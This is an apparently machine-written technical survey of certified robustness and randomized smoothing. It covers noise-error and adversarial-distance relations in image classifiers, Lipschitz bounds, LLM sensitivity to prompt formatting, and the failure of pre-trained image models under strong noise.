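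A guarantee based on the clean margin m therefore also needs a limit on how far noise lowers the average margin. If the average falls by at most Δ, then m − Δ can replace M in the bound. With two classes and exactly linear scores, Δ is zero, which is why some certificates rely on a linear approximation of the scores near x. If the sum of second derivatives never exceeds S in absolute value, Δ is at most σ²S/2. In the example, S = 8 would limit the fall to 1 and guarantee an agreement rate of 86%, but it allows an average second derivative of only 0.0026 per coordinate. With no assumption beyond L, the clean margin has to exceed Lσ√d, so a margin of 2 is enough only for σ below 0.036.

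*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) includes a proof that controls both effects. Two directions of the input determine the label, and the other d − 2 contain Gaussian noise. The proof starts from the clean margin, bounds the Lipschitz constant in the noisy directions, calculates the shift neuron by neuron and applies Gaussian concentration. For inputs outside an excluded set, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most exp(−a(log d)ᵇ) for constants a and b. The shift can be calculated because the network and the data have a simple, known structure, which is not the case for an ordinary image classifier.

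### How large L is in trained networks

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound cheaply, but all the layers rarely reach their steepest slopes together. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared this product with the steepest slope that a gradient search could find within 0.15 of an input. They tested ResNet-110, a standard image network, and LiResNet, which is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant:

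| Network | Noise level in training | Steepest slope found nearby | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

For the ordinary ResNet-110, the product is too large to give a useful guarantee, since even a score margin of 10 would certify a distance of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The slopes found by searching nearby are far smaller, but they can't certify anything because a search can miss steeper places. The search also covered only distances up to 0.15, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image much farther than that.

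Versions of ResNet-110 trained with noise had much smaller local slopes, although the product did not decline steadily. The smaller slopes suggest that training with noise makes the scores change more slowly near typical inputs.

### Lipschitz-Variance-Margin smoothing

In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) present a method that does not need L. They wanted to certify larger radii for classifiers that average over noisy copies of the input. The certified radius grows with the gap between the top class's average and the runner-up's, but the calculation must allow for sampling error. By the Gaussian–Poincaré inequality, outputs that change slowly have low variance under noise, which reduces sampling error.

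Ordinary voting loses this advantage because each noisy copy gives 1 to the winning class and 0 to the others, so a tiny change in scores near a tie can switch a copy's entire vote. When two classes are nearly tied, the votes for each have a variance of about ¼, the maximum, even if the scores hardly vary. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, has a lower variance but also narrows the gap between classes. Sparsemax, another conversion, gives low-scoring classes a probability of exactly zero and keeps more of the gap. Adjusting the temperature can move either conversion closer to all-or-nothing votes.

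The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a first batch of noisy copies and compute their scores.
2. Try softmax, sparsemax and ordinary votes at 50 temperatures, and keep the combination with the largest certified radius.
3. Draw a fresh batch, average the converted scores and subtract an allowance for sampling error based on their measured variance.
4. Return the class with the highest average and its certified radius.

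The allowance comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, and calculating it does not require L. For n samples with measured variance V, it is √(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)), so it shrinks quickly as n grows when V is small.

Delattre and colleagues tested the procedure on a pre-trained image classifier with a denoiser in front of it, without further training. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples per image and the best of three noise levels at each radius, certified accuracy was:

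| Certified radius | Ordinary votes | Lipschitz-Variance-Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| 0.25 | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| 0.75 | 41.0% | 43.8% |
| 1.0 | 29.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, the gains ranged from zero (at radius 1.5) to 2.3 percentage points (at radius 1). The benefit was much larger when both methods had to use strong noise. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33.1% to 43.2%. But lower noise gives higher certified accuracy at that radius, so the table shows a gain of only 2 points.

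These results concern the certified accuracy of an averaged classifier, not the agreement rate of the base classifier. The averaged classifier often differs from the majority vote g, since it may use softer scores. The procedure also chooses the conversion based on the input. The certificate at x covers only the conversion chosen there, not a different one that the procedure might choose at a nearby input.

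A separate experiment used a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. This constant limits how fast the averaged outputs can change, as does the averaging itself, and combining them gives a limit up to 21% lower than either alone. At radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 27% using the Lipschitz constant, 28% using averaging and 39% using both. This doesn't help with an ordinary frozen network because it has no useful known Lipschitz constant.

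The 2023 paper presented its results as the state of the art for randomized smoothing, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 follow-up returned to ordinary votes for its main ImageNet experiment. It reduced the allowance for sampling error by grouping unlikely classes together, so the permitted error probability had to cover three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes.

### Shifted margins in language models

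The clearest measurements of shift come from text, and the noise in them is not Gaussian. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) changed prompts at random without changing their meaning. Some changes altered the format, such as "Option i)" instead of "Option 1:", and others added typos, invisible characters or markup. They then analysed the effect on the final layer, which converts a vector of internal features into scores. The "noise" in their theory is the change in those features, and it can have any distribution.

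Because the final layer is linear, the distance from the features to a decision boundary can be calculated exactly. Let ρ be this distance for the original prompt, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. The theorem assumes that, within a box of possible feature changes, ρ shifts by at most b in either direction. It also assumes that the true noise leaves the box with probability at most δ, and that no event inside the box is more than K times as likely as under uniform noise. If μ is the average shift under uniform noise, and

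ρ + μ > b√(2 ln(K/(φ − δ))),

then the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − φ. The left-hand side has the same role as M in the Gaussian bound, and the right-hand side allows for spread.

At the researchers' setting of φ = 10%, this condition is stricter than necessary. The right-hand side is at least 2.15b and μ is at most b, so ρ has to exceed 1.15b. But if ρ is larger than b, every change inside the box leaves the answer correct. A version of the theorem based on Bernstein's inequality is stricter still. In the experiments, a version based on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the shift, usually certified more prompts.

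Zhou and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. They kept only tasks on which a model had at least 70% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on the original prompts and lost more than 1% under the changes. This left 19 combinations of task and model for format changes and 16 for text changes. Each task had 200 examples with 200 altered versions of each. The researchers also fitted a linear correction that predicts the shift from the features and subtracts it from the scores. The averages across tasks were:

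| Model and type of change | Relative fall in accuracy | Share of fall recovered by correction | Relative change on original prompts | Prompts certified, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% | 7.9% → 17.4% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% | 8.9% → 36.4% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% | 9.4% → 55.7% |
| Llama, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% | 20.7% → 29.5% |
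| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% | 8.8% → 13.5% |
| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% | 32.4% → 63.8% |

The certified shares come from the Chebyshev version. Llama's recovery for format changes is low largely because of one task, where the correction made a small loss much worse.

The recovery suggests that shift causes much of the damage, but the correction can also reduce spread because it varies with the altered features. Subtracting the same constant from every input tests shift more cleanly, but it worked less well. On two-class tasks, the researchers found a suitable constant for only 7 of 23 combinations of task and model. The shift evidently differs between prompts, so a single constant can't remove it.

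The experiments did not test the boundedness assumption directly. For a linear layer and a finite box, some bound b always exists, so what matters is whether the box contains nearly all of the noise. The researchers estimated the box's limits from half of the altered prompts and checked the certificates on the other half. Balanced accuracy on altered versions of certified prompts was at least 98.4% before correction and 91.9% after it, compared with the guaranteed 90%. This supports the certificates on average, but it doesn't show that each certified prompt reached 90%, and limits estimated from a sample can miss rare large shifts.

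These findings may not carry over to Gaussian noise on images. Zhou and colleagues found that the features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions, and they expect systematic shifts to matter less when there are many more directions. The Lipschitz bound does not guarantee this, because the largest shift it allows grows with √d.

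## The 2019 test of the flat-boundary formula on real networks

Ford and colleagues tested whether trained networks respond to Gaussian noise as if their decision boundaries were flat. They measured how often noise caused errors on an image, used the flat-boundary formula in reverse to predict the distance to the nearest error, and then searched for that error. Later papers usually cite the work as Gilmer and colleagues because Justin Gilmer is listed first in the published version.

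Image networks classify most noisy images correctly, yet a much smaller change, chosen deliberately, can make them fail. Researchers had proposed various special causes for these adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues ran the test to find out whether errors so close to the original image are surprising, given how often the same networks fail under noise.

### Predicting distance from the error rate

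If a network classifies the clean image correctly, its error rate under noise, p, is the same as its flip rate. For a flat boundary, p = Φ(−r/σ), and solving for the distance gives

r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p).

In the main example, a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance, so even a flat boundary would produce an error much closer than the typical noisy copy.

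The predicted distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At σ = 0.1:

| Error rate under noise | Predicted distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Even with very strong noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for that distance to exceed 5. Ford and colleagues show that changes shorter than 5 are almost invisible on ImageNet.

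Real networks have much higher error rates than these, even after training with noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images under that noise but only 77.5% on test images. The errors were not confined to a few difficult images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. By the formula, each of these images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

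### Predicted and measured distances

The study used Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 models for ImageNet. Some were trained on clean images and others on noisy ones. The study also included a CIFAR-10 network from another research group that was trained with *adversarial training*, in which the training images contain small changes chosen to cause errors.

The comparison had three steps for each image:

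1. Find the noise level at which the network makes errors on 1% of noisy copies.
2. Multiply this noise level by 2.33 to get the predicted distance.
3. Search for the nearest error with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a set limit.

Fixing the error rate at 1% makes the prediction easy to measure. With 10,000 noisy copies, the standard error of the rate is 0.1 percentage points, which shifts the predicted distance by less than 2%. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the test can't check larger predictions, which occur when the σ that gives a 1% error rate is above 0.43.

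The measured distances lay close to the predicted line. Ford and colleagues concluded that nearby errors occur at roughly the distances expected of a linear model with the same error rate under noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, with errors further away than predicted.

This is good evidence that the formula gives roughly the right distance, but weaker evidence that one can calculate an error rate from a distance. Suppose the nearest error is 20% further away than predicted, at 2.79σ instead of 2.33σ. The two distances would look close on a plot, but a flat boundary at 2.79σ would give an error rate of only 0.26%, about a quarter of the actual 1%.

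The measured distances are also only upper bounds, because an attack is not guaranteed to find an error that exists (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*). They also depend on the choice of algorithm. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends DeepFool for estimating distances because it finds particularly small changes.

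If a measured distance falls below the predicted line, the boundary can't be a single flat surface, because the nearest error is at least that close. If it falls above the line, the search may simply have missed a closer error.

The extra distance could also be real for the adversarially trained network. Nine flat boundaries at right angles to each other, all at distance r = 3.06σ, would produce a 1% error rate. At σ = 0.1, a single boundary at 2.94σ would produce the same rate if it curved towards a CIFAR-10 image in every direction with a radius of curvature of 250. In both cases, noise causes more errors than it would with a single flat boundary at the same distance.

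Adversarial training is meant to move errors further from the image, but it also improved accuracy under random noise that the network had not seen in training. This is further evidence for a link between distance and noise errors. On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network was 81.8% accurate under speckle noise, compared with 62.8% for an ordinary network. Under shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, the figures were 82.8% and 59.3%.

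### Slices through input space

Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of input space, coloured by predicted class. The main slices pass through a clean image, an error produced by random noise and the closest error the search found. A circle of radius σ√d marks the typical length of the noise.

Several slices pass through the same CIFAR-10 image, which had an error rate of about 1.7% at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts a distance of 0.106 to the nearest error for this rate, and the search found an error at 0.12. The network assigned the clean image's correct class a probability of 99.9995%, so its confidence did not indicate that an error was nearby.

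At this noise level, individual random errors are about 2.77 from the clean image. The researchers averaged a large number of them, and the network still misclassified the resulting point, which was only 0.33 away. This is expected near a flat boundary, because the errors all have a small component towards the boundary, which remains after averaging, while their much larger sideways components mostly cancel. With a perfectly flat boundary, the average would approach a distance of about 0.12 as more errors were included. An average of about 80 errors would still be 0.33 away because some of the sideways noise would remain.

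In a slice through the clean image and two random errors, by contrast, both errors lie just beyond the boundary, but the boundary doesn't seem to come near the clean image. A flat boundary can also look like this because the direction from the image to each random error is almost parallel to the boundary. A plane through the image and two such errors meets the boundary about 1.7 from the image, although the boundary's nearest point is only about 0.1 away. In another slice, the classifier assigns the error found by the search and the random error to different classes, so at least two other classes have regions near this image.

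For one CIFAR-10 slice in the main text, the printed prediction doesn't match the formula. The error rate at σ = 0.04 is 0.21%, so the formula gives 2.86 × 0.04, or about 0.115, but the paper prints 0.081. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point.

### Noise as a check on defences

If the formula holds, a defence that moves errors further from the input should also reduce errors under noise. Ford and colleagues used this to check several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. These had seemed to protect networks, but later work showed that they only stopped gradient searches from finding errors. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test could have revealed the problem.

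The check can also fail in the other direction. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to each pixel better than an ordinary network did, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The researchers attribute this to a violation of the linearity assumption.

The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. A small change leaves every pixel on the same side of the threshold and has no effect. But Gaussian noise occasionally moves a pixel far enough to cross it. With a threshold of 0.5 and σ = 0.3, the noise would switch about 5% of purely black or white pixels, or around 37 of the 784 in an MNIST image. The network's resistance to small changes is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under noise.

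### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The flat-boundary formula makes a prediction about the clean image by assuming that the boundary is flat. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* gives the same number for noisy images without assuming anything about the boundary's shape.

Let E be the set of all inputs that the network misclassifies, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in E. Now enlarge E by adding every point within a distance t of it. The inequality gives a minimum probability for the enlarged set:

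P(x + ε is within t of E) ≥ Φ(t/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)).

The inequality becomes an equality when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For any other shape of E with the same p, at least as many noisy copies lie within t of E. In this sense, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from typical noisy images.

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives t = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p), the distance in the inverted formula. So if 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. These bounds hold for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundaries.

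The inequality does not guarantee that the clean image is close to an error. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere inside a ball of radius 5.71 around a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere outside it. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside the ball. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only about 0.17 from the nearest error, within the guaranteed 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance that the flat-boundary formula predicts. Only the measurements on real networks show that errors are also close to clean images.

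The inequality also limits how well a network can resist small changes to noisy images. If half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are at least 0.5 from any error, the error rate under noise is at most Φ(−5), about 1 in 3.5 million. Ford and colleagues plotted this limit against the distances to errors that they found by searching from noisy images, using networks trained on clean images, noisy images or adversarial examples. Networks that resisted small changes better also made fewer errors under noise, as the inequality requires. A measured distance beyond the limit would only have meant that the search had missed a closer error.

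### Later tests

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2019 comparison on vision transformers or other current models. Some studies have measured one of the two quantities it compared. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports the accuracy of pre-trained transformers under Gaussian noise, but accuracy alone doesn't give the distance to the nearest error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures distances from natural images to the region of a chosen class, such as "truck", across many models. It doesn't compare those distances with error rates under noise, and the chosen class may not be the nearest one.

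Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the closest later experiment in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They used a gradient-based attack to find a small change that made a network fail. Then they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that change's length, and recorded whether any caused an error. This noise is uniform instead of Gaussian, but in high dimensions its component along a fixed direction is almost normal, so the flat-boundary calculation still works.

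The table compares their results on test images with that calculation, which assumes a flat boundary exactly at the attack's distance. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over networks that each separate two classes.

| Network | Noise radius ÷ attack length | Images with at least one error | Flat-boundary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.17% | practically 0 |
| Small VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.57% | practically 0 |
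| Small VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40.57% | 0.003% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 10 | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 10 | 1.4% | practically 0 |

On CIFAR-10 the prediction for the largest radius is too low by a factor of more than 10,000, but the discrepancy in distance is modest. An image with an even chance of at least one error in 2,000 draws has an error rate of about 0.035%. Inverting the formula for that rate gives a distance to the nearest error of 0.61 times the distance found by the attack. The attack may have missed closer errors, or the boundary may bend. A uniform bend towards the image, with a radius of curvature of about 130 times the distance found by the attack, would be enough to explain the discrepancy.

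The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the experiment used only short noise. With a flat boundary, noise must be about 167 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cause 1% errors on a typical ImageNet image, but the experiment went up to only 10 times the attack's length. Most images had no errors in this range, which is consistent with a flat boundary but also with many other shapes. For the few images that had errors, a flat boundary could explain them only if it were less than about a tenth of the attack's length away.

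Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, whereas Ford and colleagues recommend error rates under noise as a practical measure of robustness. Much of this disagreement comes from how they scale the noise. If the noise's length stays at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary, its component towards the boundary shrinks as the dimension grows, and errors become exponentially rare. Ford and colleagues instead increase σ until errors reach 1%, so the noise can be much longer than the distance to the boundary. They also found that training with noise moderately improved resistance to small adversarial changes, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy.

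*Persistent Classification* (Bell and Glickenstein, 2024) develops part of the 2019 method to study the geometry around an image, as an alternative to using the distance to the boundary. It adjusts the noise level for each image until a chosen share of noisy copies keep the image's predicted class. When that share is 99%, the result is the same as the noise level for 1% errors.

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from nearby errors to error rates. The method runs an attack, then concentrates random samples around the errors it finds and corrects for the uneven sampling. It doesn't assume a flat boundary, and it can measure error rates too low for ordinary sampling. Tit and Furon report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the quality of the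 attack and can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

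## Off-the-shelf image models under stronger noise

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula with noise just strong enough to cause an error rate of about 1%. Much stronger noise can change a large share of the predictions of models that had no special training, and some of these models fail almost completely.

### Accuracy of 1,174 pre-trained models

The broadest measurements come from *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, a September 2025 study of all 1,174 pre-trained models in timm, a public library of image classifiers. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise, drawing σ at random between 0.2 and 0.44. At the midpoint of 0.32, a noise vector on a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 124. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract gives the same main figures, so the results describe models available in 2025.

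The table shows a selection of vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together. The share of predictions that changed is at least the fall in accuracy and at most the sum of the two error rates.

| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Share of predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 224 × 224 input | 85.8% | 76.6% | 9.2% to 38% |
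| Base, 224 × 224 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3% to 44% |
| Base, 384 × 384, older training method | 84.2% | 54.9% | 29.3% to 61% |
| Tiny, 224 × 224 | 75.5% | 40.3% | 35.1% to 84% |
| Tiny, 384 × 384 | 78.4% | 30.5% | 47.9% to 91% |

Accuracy on clean images predicts these results poorly. The second and third models are almost equally accurate on clean images but differ by 16 points under noise. The last model's average agreement rate was at most 52%, about what a single flat boundary would give under extremely strong noise.

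### Four design choices

The study links four design choices to better results under noise: larger patches or first-layer filters, lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP, which trains models to match images with captions. The researchers ranked existing models by accuracy before and after adding noise, and also trained or fine-tuned networks while varying one feature at a time.

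**Patch size.** A filter that averages k × k pixels divides the noise variance by k², because independent errors partly cancel. The study proves that the variance falls at this rate for any family of filters that suppresses fine detail strongly enough. Doubling the patch width would then halve the noise's standard deviation. But trained filters also respond to edges and textures, and the study checked this condition only for simple averaging and Gaussian filters.

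The existing models don't clearly support this finding. These three differ only in patch size:

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Fall (points) | Places gained in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 327 |

The model with the largest patches gained the most places but lost the most accuracy. It started in 719th place, so it had far more room to rise than models that started higher. The study's most striking gain, 506 places, was made by a model that started in 1,075th place. In all seven pairs of models with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, the model with 32-pixel patches was less accurate under noise. Its drop from clean accuracy was smaller than the other model's in four pairs and larger in three.

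The controlled experiments are better evidence. They used ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on five smaller datasets and tested with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. Larger first-layer filters improved accuracy under noise.

**Input resolution.** The results for existing models match those of the controlled experiments. The study's main table contains 12 pairs of transformers that differ only in resolution, with one taking 384 × 384 images and the other 224 × 224 or 256 × 256. In all 12 pairs, the lower-resolution model was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under noise. In nine of them, it was also more accurate under noise.

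The proposed explanation is again averaging. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels across, with proper smoothing, reduces the noise variance per pixel to about 34% of its original value. This explanation works only if the noise is added before the image is shrunk, because noise added afterwards has the same σ per pixel at either resolution.

Many networks pool neighbouring internal values by taking their average or maximum. Averaging k values with independent noise divides the noise variance by k and introduces no bias. Taking the maximum introduces a positive bias, because it tends to select values that the noise has raised. For four equal values whose noise has standard deviation s, the maximum is too high by 1.03s on average, and its mean squared error is 1.55s², compared with 0.25s² for the average. Inside a trained network, the noise in neighbouring values is usually correlated,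 so averaging will help less than this calculation suggests.

In a controlled test, the researchers replaced the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with average pooling and trained the network five times on each of five datasets. Average accuracy under noise rose on every dataset, from 27.3% to 43.1% on photographs of aircraft but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on photographs of birds. The increase on birds is within the variation between training runs.

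The width of the first layers can matter more than pooling. Two ResNet variants, C and S, use the same pooling, but C has 32 channels in its first layer and S has 64. On the aircraft photographs, C scored 26.1% under noise and S scored 5.5%.

Most models normalize an image before the first layer by subtracting a constant from each pixel value and dividing by another. Many supervised transformers divide by 0.5, while CLIP models divide by about 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the colour channel. Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 after normalization in those transformers and up to 0.38 in CLIP models. CLIP's smaller divisors make the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant up to 1.91 times larger.

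The division scales up the image's pixel values and the noise by the same factor, so the noise is no stronger relative to the image. The score margin may grow too, so a larger bound doesn't by itself imply that more predictions change.

In experiments that fine-tuned six CLIP models on photographs of pets, dividing by 0.5 instead of the CLIP constants raised accuracy under noise by 6.5 to 21.6 points. In the largest case, it rose from 54.0% to 75.6%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.8%. An ordinary supervised transformer gained only 1 point from the same change. The Lipschitz bound changes by the same factor for both kinds of model, so it can't explain the difference between them. Because the models were fine-tuned with the new constants, the gains may not carry over to a frozen model whose constants are changed after training.

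The comparison of existing models is weaker here as well. Among eight base-sized transformers on ImageNet, the four CLIP models lost 14.9 to 18.2 points, and the other four lost 10.6 to 20.9.

### The majority vote without noise training

Voting over many noisy copies doesn't necessarily repair the damage. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, developed a method that removes noise before a frozen classifier. As a baseline, they also calculated the majority vote of the same classifiers with no denoiser. For each certified radius, they chose the noise level with the highest certified accuracy and also reported the ordinary accuracy of the vote at that level. The baseline results were as follows, with certified accuracy in brackets:

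| Network | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 37% (18%) | 5% (1%) | 5% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 44% (26%) | 5% (2%) | 5% (1%) | 0% (0%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 49% (32%) | 12% (4%) | 12% (2%) | 0% (0%) |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 10% (7%) | 9% (3%) | 9% (0%) | 16% (0%) |

This ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on clean ImageNet images, so an accuracy of 12% means the vote differed from the clean prediction, or had no clear winner, for at least 64% of images. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%.

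The results table doesn't list the noise levels, but the certified radii help narrow them down. The experiments used σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that sampling can certify is about 3.2σ, or 0.38 at σ = 0.12 and 0.80 at σ = 0.25. The 12% result appears at radii 0.5 and 0.75 but not at 1.0, so it almost certainly comes from σ = 0.25. By the same reasoning, the 49% comes from σ = 0.12 and the 0% from σ = 0.5 or above.

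These figures may slightly understate the accuracy of the majority vote. The certification procedure abstains unless it can establish that one class receives more than half of the votes, and each abstention counts as an error. The majority vote doesn't have this requirement.

The noisy images still contain the information needed to classify them. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 70% at radius 0.5, while the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 12%. The transformers in the 2025 study also did far better than the ordinary ResNet-50, even though they faced stronger noise on average and made only single predictions. They differ from it in architecture, training data and image augmentation, so the comparison doesn't show why they did better.

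### Why the flat-boundary formula can fit slight noise but not strong noise

A single flat boundary never makes the majority vote differ from the clean prediction, so it can't explain the collapse of these networks. A boundary that looks flat under slight noise can behave very differently under strong noise, because curvature reduces the effective distance to the boundary by an amount that grows with σ².

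Suppose an ImageNet photograph lies at distance 0.25 from a boundary that bends towards it in every direction with a radius of curvature of 20,000. The effective-distance calculation gives:

| Noise level σ | Agreement with a flat boundary | Agreement with the curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 8% |

At σ = 0.093, the curved boundary gives a 1% error rate. The flat-boundary formula would convert that rate to a distance of about 0.22, only 13% below the true 0.25. A test like Ford and colleagues' would probably count this as a good match. At σ = 0.5, agreement for the same boundary is only 8%.

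However, curvature near the original image probably isn't the whole explanation. At σ = 0.25, noisy ImageNet images lie about 97 units from the originals, in a region where training on clean images did not directly constrain the network, so its predictions there depend on how it extrapolates.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as images become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the image. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training data, which are 10% for each class in CIFAR-10.

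They traced the drift through a small digit classifier and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using increasingly rotated or noisy images:

1. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of ordinary images lie mostly along those directions.
2. The features of unfamiliar images lie along them less, so multiplying by the weights produces a smaller signal.
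3. The signal shrinks further in later layers, until constants built into the network, such as the bias added at each layer, dominate the output.

To check the last step, Kang and colleagues set the signal in one of the final layers to zero. The output was close to the class frequencies in the training data. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that features outside a narrow set of directions produce small outputs.

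This mechanism would shift the average score margin as well as spread the margins around it. Suppose an image gives its class a lead of 8.5, but the network's constants favour another class by 0.5, so the clean score margin is 8. If noise shrinks the image's contribution to 5%, the margin becomes 0.425 − 0.5 = −0.075, and the prediction changes even if all noisy copies have the same margin.

The drift towards class frequencies appeared across eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers found exceptions, including adversarial examples, and can't yet predict when the drift will occur.

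### Where the noisy predictions go

In experiments, classifiers often assign strongly noised images to just one or two classes. A model at chance accuracy may therefore predict some classes much more often than others.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested three ImageNet networks and five people on photographs from 16 everyday categories. They added uniform noise, which gives each pixel a random change of up to a stated width in either direction. A width of 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, but it had a large effect on the networks:

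| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Minimum share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7% |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4% |

The minimum share for people treats the two conditions as if they used the same photographs, although each person saw every photograph only once.

At a noise width of 0.6 or more (σ = 0.35 or above), AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified nearly every image as "bottle". The noise was uniform, but uniform noise is nearly normal along most directions, so Gaussian noise might well have a similar effect. The noise was also identical in all three colour channels of the greyscale photographs, which made it stronger along some directions than independent noise would be.

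Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found the same preference in a deeper network, ResNet-152, which classified almost every image as "bottle" under strong uniform noise. When they instead disturbed the phases of an image's spatial frequencies, the network classified most images as "dog" or "bird". The preferred class therefore depends on the type of distortion, and in the 2017 experiments it also varied between networks.

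The preference for "bottle" is hard to reconcile with a complete return to the training frequencies. For each of the 16 categories, the 2018 study added up a network's probabilities for all the matching ImageNet classes. Over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if the network gave each class a probability roughly equal to its training frequency, "dog" would total more than 10%, far more than "bottle". The 2017 paper also concluded that the networks' answers did not match the training frequencies.

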